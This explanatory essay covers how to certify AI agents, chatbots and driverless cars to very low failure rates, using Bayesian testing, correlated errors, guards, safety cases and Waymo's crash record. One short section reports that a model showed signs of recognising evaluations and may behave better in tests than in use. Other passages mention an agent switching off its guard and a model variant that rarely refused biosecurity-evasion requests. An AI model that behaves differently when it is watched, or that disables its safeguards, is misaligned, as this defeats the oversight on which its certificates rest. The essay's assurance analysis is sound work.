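Knowledge of how a system works might support stricter limits than random tests and importance sampling can. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone supports only modest claims. They also considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process, experience with similar products, backup systems and mathematical proof, but thought that none of these could support a limit as strict as the aircraft industry's one failure in a billion hours.

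Regulators still certify airliners, and the safety record of airliners suggests that they are mostly right to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers first study the design until they are confident that it has few or no faults. The tests then add to that confidence.

### Combining a prior belief with tests

*Conservative Bayesian inference* calculates how much such a belief adds to the test results. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and at best they could defend a single statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some value. The conservative method accepts that statement and uses the prior consistent with it that gives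 the most pessimistic result.

Suppose an agent pays invoices, and a regulator requires it to pay the wrong account less than once in 10,000 invoices. A separate, conventional program checks every account number. After studying this design, an assessor is 90% confident that the agent makes the mistake at most once in a million invoices. The least favourable prior that fits this belief puts all of the 90% at one in a million, the highest rate the belief allows for it. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, because agents that barely break the limit are the hardest to detect by testing.

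The agent then pays 10,000 test invoices correctly. An agent that fails once in a million would do so 99% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 37% of the time. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037. The assessor's confidence that the agent meets the limit is now 0.891/(0.891 + 0.037), or 96%. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence would have required 30,000 invoices paid without error.

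Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question of how far driverless cars must drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their assessor has some confidence, before any road tests, that the cars are 100 times safer than that. If θ is this prior confidence, ε the failure rate it refers to, *p* the limit and *c* the confidence the regulator wants, the number of failure-free tests is approximately

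*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ)/((1 − *c*)θ)]/(*p* − ε).

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free invoices for 95% confidence | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 | 476 million |
| 50% | 30,000 | 273 million |
| 90% | 7,500 | 69 million |
| 95% | none | none |
| Zero-failure rule (no prior) | 30,000 | 275 million |

A strong prior cuts the number of tests needed to a quarter, and a weak one nearly doubles it. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests, because the prior alone meets the target. "95% confidence" also means different things in the two methods. Under the zero-failure rule, it means that a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the Bayesian calculation, it means the assessor believes there is a 95% chance that this particular system meets the limit.

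The assessor can't use this method to claim a failure rate below one in a million, however many invoices the agent pays correctly, because the original belief didn't cover rates lower than that.

A failure during the test adds much more to the required mileage than it does under the ordinary rule. For a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1.2 billion under the ordinary rule. Zhao and colleagues' prior allows for cars that would kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would be extremely unlikely to cause a death in the first few billion miles, so a death counts heavily against the belief that the cars are that good.

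An update can also require many more test miles. Suppose the developer releases a new version after the old one has completed its 69 million miles. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The 90% prior came from studying the old design, so it applies only partly to the new version.

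Even with a sound prior, reaching a billion hours takes time. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest claiming only the reliability needed for the next year. With strong prior confidence, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely, so 10,000 hours of testing could support a claim about a first year in which a few copies run for 100,000 hours in total. That year's record then supports a claim about the following year. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the first users bear more risk than later ones.

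### Where the prior comes from

To judge how strongly to believe that a system is free of safety faults, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of them. For driverless cars, they base this belief mainly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car, and not on the network that does the driving.

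Language models have hardly any such record. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers have limited control over what a network learns and little ability to inspect it. In their example, a developer removes race from the training data to prevent racial bias, but the network may still infer race from postcodes.

Even the makers of conventional software can be wrong about their own design. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a product whose developer had tried to make sure that it didn't depend on GPS signals in any way, and assured the assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. An assessor who had turned the developer's assurance into a 95% prior would have needed no tests, and could have missed the dependence on GPS.

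### When passing every test lowers confidence

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this. For example, the test cases may all be easy, or the grader may miss failures, in which case one success makes the next almost certain.

They start with an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and a limit of one in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also sees a 1% chance that the tests succeed or fail together. Under the least favourable prior, confidence that the system meets the limit first rises and then collapses:

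| Tests, all without failure | Confidence that the limit is met |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1 million | 0.3% |

A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests, but any system will pass tests that can't reveal failures. After a million successes, a broken test is therefore a much better explanation than a system with that failure rate, even though the assessor initially thought a broken test unlikely.

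Part of this collapse in confidence comes from the method's pessimistic prior, which sets every good system's failure rate at exactly one in 100,000. A much better system would easily pass a million tests. When Salako and Zhao assume that the system may have no faults, confidence levels off instead, at just under 99% with the numbers above. They consider that assumption reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but not for a driverless car, and a language model is surely more like the car.

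Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can matter with far fewer than a million tests. In one example, if the tests are certain to be independent, 100,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 tests at 99% confidence. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that bound to one failure in ten tests.

A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the tests can detect failures. If enough successes follow, confidence can approach certainty. Testers can get some of the same benefit without waiting for the system to fail by planting known failures among the answers.

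### Backup systems that fail together

If one system fails on one demand in 10,000, and a second system that checks it does too, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and claim one failure in 100 million. This is valid only if the failures are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the failures, the two fail together with probability

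*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one example, two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% fail together 0.5% of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they aren't.

Correlation between two systems' failures matters more when the failures are rarer. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that rate to about one in a million. At 0.1 it is one in 100,000, and at 0.3 it is one in 33,000, so the second system prevents only about 70% of the first system's failures.

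The classic evidence against independence comes from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 missile-interception experiment, which Ron and colleagues later repeated with AI agents. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if failures were independent. The programmers had worked separately and still made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

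AI models share even more, including much of their training data. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false statements. Under one method of reading the models' internal calculations, the correlation between their errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method that share rose slightly. Errors seem to be even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

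Adding more models helps less than adding independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. By this formula, no number of similarly correlated models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. People often disagree about these ambiguous sentences, so some of the errors are debatable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions with definite answers, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

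You also can't calculate how often a group of models will all fail together just from how often each pair does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures could be mistakes in the answer key, which would mark correct answers wrong. Still, a regulator who hears that five models check each other should ask for the measured rate at which all five fail, rather than accept one calculated from pairs.

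These experiments involve error rates of several per cent, and nobody has measured the correlation between models that each fail once in 10,000 demands. It could be lower, but without a measurement a developer has no basis for multiplying the models' failure rates. Knowledge of the design helps here mainly to identify the worst combinations. Kim and colleagues found two Meta models that, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A regulator could have learned by asking that one was built on a close relative of the other.

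### Development standards

Aviation authorities base much of their confidence in flight software on how its makers develop it. The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels. The strictest, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, requires developers to meet 71 objectives, many of them checked by someone other than the person who did the work. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself.

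Following a careful development process doesn't prove a failure probability. DO-178C explicitly rules out treating a software level as a failure rate, so engineers can't use a failure rate in their safety calculations just because the software met the strictest level. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate two of the lower levels with one failure in 1,000 and one in a million, but call such pairings speculative. Careful developers can also faithfully implement a bad requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the failures in which components met their requirements, but the requirements themselves may have been at fault.

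Such a standard would be hard to apply to a trained network. Nobody writes requirements for individual weights, so the weights can't be traced back to requirements. Code coverage is also meaningless, because a network performs almost the same calculations on every input, and a single question will run nearly all of the code. A standard could instead regulate what developers control: where the training data came from, which situations it covers, who checked the labels, and which tests each version had to pass. Inspecting the network's internal calculations might one day replace code review, but in the 2025 edition of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby thought it was still some way from providing the understanding needed.

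Records of this kind would help an assessor reject careless developers. But the assessor could not turn them into a prior of 90% without also knowing how often models developed this way have met their limits, and so far nobody has enough such models to estimate that.

### Mathematical proof

For some networks, engineers can prove that a certain failure never happens. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that computes how a drone should turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron passes on its input if positive and otherwise outputs zero, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off neurons, which is too many to check one by one.

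In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues described a program that rules out enormous numbers of combinations at once. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is straight ahead at certain distances and approaching, none of the 42 networks concerned will report that there is no conflict. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input in the stated range, so no upper confidence bound is necessary. The program also found an input that violated another property. Some of the proofs took more than a day to compute.

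Each of these networks has about 13,000 weights, and even Llama-3.1-8B has 600,000 times as many. Later programs can handle larger networks than Reluplex could, but Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that guarantees of *robustness*, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the output, had not yet been achieved for a driverless car's object detector. Robustness is also less than a regulator wants, because a robust detector can still be consistently wrong, for example by mistaking a certain pedestrian for a signpost however the light changes.

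A bigger obstacle than size may be stating precisely what to prove. An engineer can describe an approaching aircraft with five numbers, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every dangerous answer about drug doses.

A more promising approach is to prove something about a simpler program that guards the network, rather than about the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that has to stay inside a fixed area. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and then take over. The network's behavior doesn't then need to be predictable, as long as leaving the area is the only failure that matters.

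Such a guard also lets an assessor multiply the agent's failure rate by the probability that the guard has a fault. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's database once in 1,000 tasks, and an assessor is 99% confident that the guard has no fault that would let a deletion through. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that the probability of a deletion is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 tasks. The multiplication is valid because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on the task. Two failure rates can't simply be multiplied, because a hard task may defeat both systems. The result is an average that reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the guard, with a 99% chance that the deletion rate is zero and a 1% chance that it is as high as one in 1,000.

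Guards work best when an ordinary program can recognise the failure. A guard that keeps a car away from pedestrians must first detect them, and it probably needs its own neural network to do that.

### The safety case

An assessor who has test results, development records and a proof about a guard still needs to show that together they support the claim. A *safety case* is an argument that does this. It starts with a main claim, for example that an agent deletes a customer's database less than once in a million tasks, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one. Nuclear regulators have long used safety cases, and UN rules on automated driving require them.

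For the database, the smaller claims might be that the agent rarely attempts a deletion, that the guard recognises every command that could cause one, that the agent can't switch off the guard, that the test tasks resemble real ones, and that the grader detects missing data. Random tests support the first claim, and a proof might support the second. The main benefit of listing these claims is that a critic can see what is missing, and might ask, for example, whether the guard also stops overwriting.

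A safety case can also simply defend a conclusion that everyone has already reached. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades.

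Some engineers therefore want each safety case to state how confident the reader should be in its main claim. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of five claims and the argument needs all of them, the doubts can add up to 25%. To be sure of at least 95% confidence overall, the assessor would need 99% confidence in each claim.

The 95% is open to objection because nobody measured it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such confidence as a subjective probability, and two engineers with the same documents may choose very different figures. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed ways of calculating confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that the techniques could give implausible results, and that their inventors had mostly supported them with illustrative examples instead of experiments.

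A regulator who approves the system without putting a number on the argument has still judged it good enough. Stating a number at least lets others see how much depends on it. For the agent that pays invoices, lowering the prior from 90% to 50% adds about 22,000 tests. If each test were a short question to Claude Fable 5.2, these would cost about $530, and the regulator could insist on the lower prior. At $30 each for long agent tasks, they would cost about $670,000, which would give the developer a strong reason to argue for 90%. Someone else should therefore choose the prior, before the tests begin.

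## Does a failure rate measured in tests hold in real use?

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a system and one operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs the system receives. Users rely on a certificate after testing, when the developer may have changed the system and users may be asking different questions. Either change can make the measured rate wrong.

### A different mix of demands

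Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose in one of every 1,000 answers about dialysis patients and one of every million answers about other patients. If 0.1% of the test questions are about dialysis patients, the measured failure rate is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 2 per million. At a hospital with a large kidney ward, where 1% of the questions are about dialysis patients, the same chatbot's failure rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 per million.

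A longer test with the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem. After 300 million questions, the tester would know the rate of 2 per million to within about 8%, but its estimate for the hospital would still be wrong by a factor of 5.5. If the tester reports the rate for dialysis questions separately, each buyer can calculate the overall rate for its own mix.

Buyers often don't know their mix precisely either. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the *imprecise Dirichlet model* to estimate a range for each situation's share from a log of past demands. If a situation appears *m* times among *M* demands, its expected share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior beliefs, usually 1 or 2. With one dialysis question in a log of 1,000 and *s* = 2, the expected share is 0.1% to 0.3% and the failure rate is 2 to 4 per million. That range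 may be too narrow for a regulator, since the ordinary 95% upper bound on the share is almost 0.5%, which would put the failure rate near 6 per million.

A certificate can state the mix of questions for which it is valid. If the limit is 5 failures per million, this chatbot meets it as long as dialysis questions make up no more than 0.4% of use, and the certificate should lapse above that share. The operator can easily check the share, because at the limit 10,000 questions include about 40 on dialysis but, on average, only 0.05 dangerous answers. A change in the mix therefore shows up long before a change in the failure rate. However, this method protects only against situations that somebody already knows are risky.

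### The same question in other words

Staff at two hospitals may ask equally often about dialysis, but those at one may type full sentences and those at the other abbreviations. Zhao therefore separates how often users make a demand from how they phrase it. The phrasing can matter more than the topic. Angell and colleagues raised one request's risk of failure from under one in a million to 19% by harmless rewording. If one user in 10,000 chose a wording that bad, those users would add 19 failures per million.

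A tester can use an AI model to generate rewordings of a request and find the risky ones, but this doesn't show how often people use each wording. Zhao suggests estimating that from how past users phrased and edited their requests. If the frequencies remain uncertain, the tester can calculate the failure rate using the plausible frequencies that make it highest.

Inputs other than text vary too. CSET gives the example of a model that detects tumours in medical images and is then given images from another hospital's equipment. If a hospital buys a scanner from a different maker, the certificate should not cover the new scanner's images until someone has tested the model on them, even though the hospital may consider the purchase routine.

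### New versions

An update can improve a model's average score and still break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open models. Of the problems counted in one programming set, each older version solved between 121 and 296, and its newer version failed 17 to 40 of those. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random word choice doesn't explain the losses. On a different question, one older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer version chose the howler monkey.

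Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break, for example from the new model's confidence. No signal worked best for every task and update, so a tester can't safely retest only the answers that seem likely to break.

Small updates usually break less than large ones, but they can still push a system over a very low failure limit. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often new versions got worse at judging whether a document was relevant to a search. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of 2.3%, or 23,000 per million, which the study calls remarkably low. If an update broke that share of a medical chatbot's answers, and one in 10,000 of the broken answers was dangerous, it would add 2.3 dangerous failures per million answers, which exceeds a limit of one in a million.

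Failures can also come from the software and servers around a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug from August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. On Google's cloud platform, the share was below 0.0004%, so a tester using that platform would almost certainly have missed the problem.

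Another bug sometimes made the chips discard the most likely next token, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), so the same question could work on one try and fail on the next. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had similar problems in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful. A test that runs a fresh session without a break would never trigger this bug. Another change instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal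 testing showed no harm, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

Outsiders often can't tell whether anything has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, and suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause. But one failure is weak evidence of this, because a model that chooses words partly by chance can fail on a second try even if nothing has changed.

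A certificate should therefore identify the whole configuration. Zhao's list includes the weights, the standing instructions, the filters, the documents the model can search and the rules that route requests. A deliberate change to any of these should end the certificate unless the new version passes its own test. Repeating the test for every release is affordable for short questions but not for long agent tasks, so an agent's operator might keep the certified version for high-stakes work while the new one builds up evidence. (Waymo has the same difficulty with its driverless cars, since it changes both their software and their territory.)

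Comparing each new version of a system with the last can reduce the work of grading, but not the number of test runs. *RADE* (2026) proposes running both versions on the same requests and measuring *D*, the share for which the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing a payment to authorising it. It recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from past use. If a failure depends only on the type of outcome, the new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's plus *D*. To show that *D* is below one in a million, the tester would still need 3 million requests without a change. But if the type of outcome changes for 1% of 3 million requests, people have to check only those 30,000 cases. The method misses a drug dose that changes from right to wrong, because both versions gave an answer and so the type of outcome didn't change.

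Someone has to notice a change before they can cancel a certificate because of it, so the operator also has to keep testing the live service. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would do this.

Changing the grader can also change the measured failure rate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in AI models that score essays. All five changed how strictly the model scored, and the direction varied even between versions from one company. If an operator updates its grader and the measured failure rate doubles, the system may be no worse than before. The certificate needn't lapse, but the old and new graders should score the same saved answers before anyone compares failure rates from before and after the update.

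### Users who adapt

People give a system harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose an agent fails on one easy task in 10,000 and one hard task in 100, and hard tasks make up 1% of its work. Its overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the share of hard tasks grows by one percentage point a month, the failure rate doubles in two months even though the agent hasn't changed. A certificate for a new product should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a few months at first, unless the operator shows that the mix of tasks has stayed within the stated limits.

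Users don't always adapt, however. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level in March 2026, some users complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a visible control to change the setting, but most users kept the default. A certificate for the higher setting would have covered only a minority of users.

Hostile users deliberately adapt their prompts to make a model fail. A strange wording that causes a failure adds almost nothing to the failure rate while hardly anyone types it, but it adds more once someone publishes it and others start using it.

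A failure rate for ordinary use can completely miss a weakness of this kind. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model, with some of its safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Ordinary users almost never ask for such help, so the two variants could have had nearly the same failure rate in an ordinary profile. (Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout.)

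The certificate for ordinary use should therefore state that it excludes attacks, and a separate security certificate should cover resistance to them. The security certificate should lapse as soon as someone demonstrates a working attack, even if the attack has not yet caused harm.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, extra test runs only measure its test behaviour more precisely. A regulator could compare the test results with a random sample of real conversations, and suspend the certificate if failures are clearly more common in the sample. For very rare failures, the sample would have to be about as large as the test.

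Tests built from real work are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. In a later note on the card's alignment tests, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What records of use can hide

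A record of real use avoids some of these problems, but many records don't distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that claims based on such records can be "dangerously optimistic" even when the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference.

One example is a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. Before seeing the record, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, counting both types of failure. The assessor also assumes that neither type is rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly looser limit on the total failure rate. About 900 billion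 decisions without a failure provide that confidence, but the monitor then fails once.

| What the assessor knows about the failure | Further failure-free decisions needed to restore 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Only that it happened | about 10 billion |
| Which type it was | about 10 trillion |
| Which type it was, with no minimum assumed for each type | no number is enough |

If 10,000 cars each made ten such decisions a second, they would make 10 billion decisions in a little over a day and 10 trillion in more than three years.

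Knowing how the monitor failed makes the assessor demand more evidence, because a good monitor might make nearly all its mistakes in one way. Suppose such a monitor allows dangerous manoeuvres about once in nine billion decisions but intervenes needlessly only once in 10¹⁵. If the observed failure is a needless intervention, a monitor slightly worse than the limit that mostly fails this way is about 100,000 times more likely to have produced it than the good monitor. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can't make this comparison, and so treats the failure as unremarkable.

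The numbers are extreme because the method uses the least favourable prior, and Salako and Muhammad chose the failure limits for illustration. But the result isn't very sensitive to the assumed minimum. With a minimum of one in a trillion for each type, the formula still requires nearly 6 trillion further decisions.

If the record omits the failure types, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. With two failures there are three combinations. Recording the types is better but takes work. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to determine whether braking was necessary.

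The operator of a medical chatbot should likewise record refusals separately from dangerous doses. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes other ways operating data can mislead, for example if nobody counted the opportunities for failure or if the data come from a different kind of use. Complaints are a poor count of failures, because a user who believes a wrong dose is correct has no reason to complain. Reading the conversations would help, but privacy rules can limit access to them. Anthropic's rules limit its engineers' access, which made its 2025 bugs harder to find.

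After a single failure, the regulator should recalculate the confidence for that type of failure and suspend the certificate only if the result is too low. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment, so an operator can't simply add up years of records from different versions.

### Can a general-purpose model have a failure rate?

A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra may write a poem for one user and manage a company's payments for another. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and conclude that there is "no fixed demand distribution against which to integrate a failure rate".

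This is true of the future, but the model had a failure rate last month, equal to its failures divided by its demands, even if nobody knows either number. With more than a billion users, the overall mix of uses may change slowly enough for last month's rate to be a fair forecast. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the model as a collection of tasks, such as law and programming, and weight each by its share of use. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it suits a chatbot better than an agent that keeps a memory between sessions.

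The larger problem is that an average over a billion people is a poor guide to the failure rate any one of them will see. In the dialysis example, a chatbot that fails 2 times per million on average fails 1,000 times per million for a doctor who asks only about dialysis patients.

One solution is to certify each use separately. The employer or hospital knows roughly what it will ask, so the test can measure the failure rate its own users will see. But if 10,000 businesses each spent $72,000 to test Claude Fable 5.2 with 3 million short questions, the total would be $720 million, and they would largely be repeating each other's work. Small firms would probably skip the test unless the law required it.

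A regulator could instead publish a reference profile and have every developer test against it, much as car makers measure fuel consumption on a standard driving cycle, so that buyers could compare models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive of its kind, and a regulator could start from something similar. Developers might tune their models to the reference profile, so the regulator would need to keep the actual questions secret and replace them regularly. It should also publish a failure rate for each category, since few buyers' use will match the average mix.

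The third possibility is to ignore the profile and certify particular failures under the worst conditions that testers can find. An overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in different situations, so it can't be higher than the rate in the worst one. If an agent pays the wrong account less than once in a million invoices in every situation it can encounter, its overall rate is below that limit for every buyer. Testing 1,000 situations to this standard takes 3 billion runs, which a developer could afford for short questions but not for long agent tasks. The certificate should lapse when anyone finds a worse situation.

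For most of what a chatbot does, this approach would give a limit too high to be useful. The dialysis chatbot would get a limit of 1,000 failures per million, even though the hospital sees only 11 per million, and a single risky rewording could push the limit far higher. The approach works much better when a conventional program, such as a payment system that rejects unknown accounts, blocks the failure however the model behaves.

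A regulator can therefore certify a general-purpose model for a few failures of this kind and require a separate certificate for each high-stakes use. For everything else, failure rates by category on a reference profile would help buyers choose between models, but they wouldn't justify promising any one buyer how often the model will fail in that buyer's use.

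## What does the record of driverless cars show about proving safety in service?

Another way to measure how often a system fails is to put it into service and count the failures. Driverless cars have the largest public record of this. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death seemed far more than any test fleet could drive. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have covered that distance by early July, but it is less clear whether it did so without a death.

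### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate and derived from those figures. The last column gives the 95% range for each reduction, assuming the human figure is exact.

| Worst result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
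|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that the other driver caused. The first row leaves out any crash for which Waymo couldn't get the police report.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total miles in state records for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Location matters a lot, since Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

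Waymo also assumes, based on a federal estimate, that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the 183 injury crashes would compare with about 700 for human drivers, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows lack this correction, so they may understate Waymo's advantage.

The benchmark is the average driver in a car of average age, a comparison that Koopman and Widen criticise. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers their objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. But that result rests on only two injury claims, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

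### Other checks on the figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper using Waymo's method, covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the June 2026 data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. Rear-end collisions fell much less, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

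The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators filed between mid-2021 and the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This meant they didn't need to guess how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities (95% range 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

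The judgement is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo. For some kinds of crash, there are too few data for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but its true rate could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among the more serious crashes of all American operators, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't explain why Waymo has fewer airbag deployments, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

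### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. Three crashes in the record to June 2026 caused a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing.

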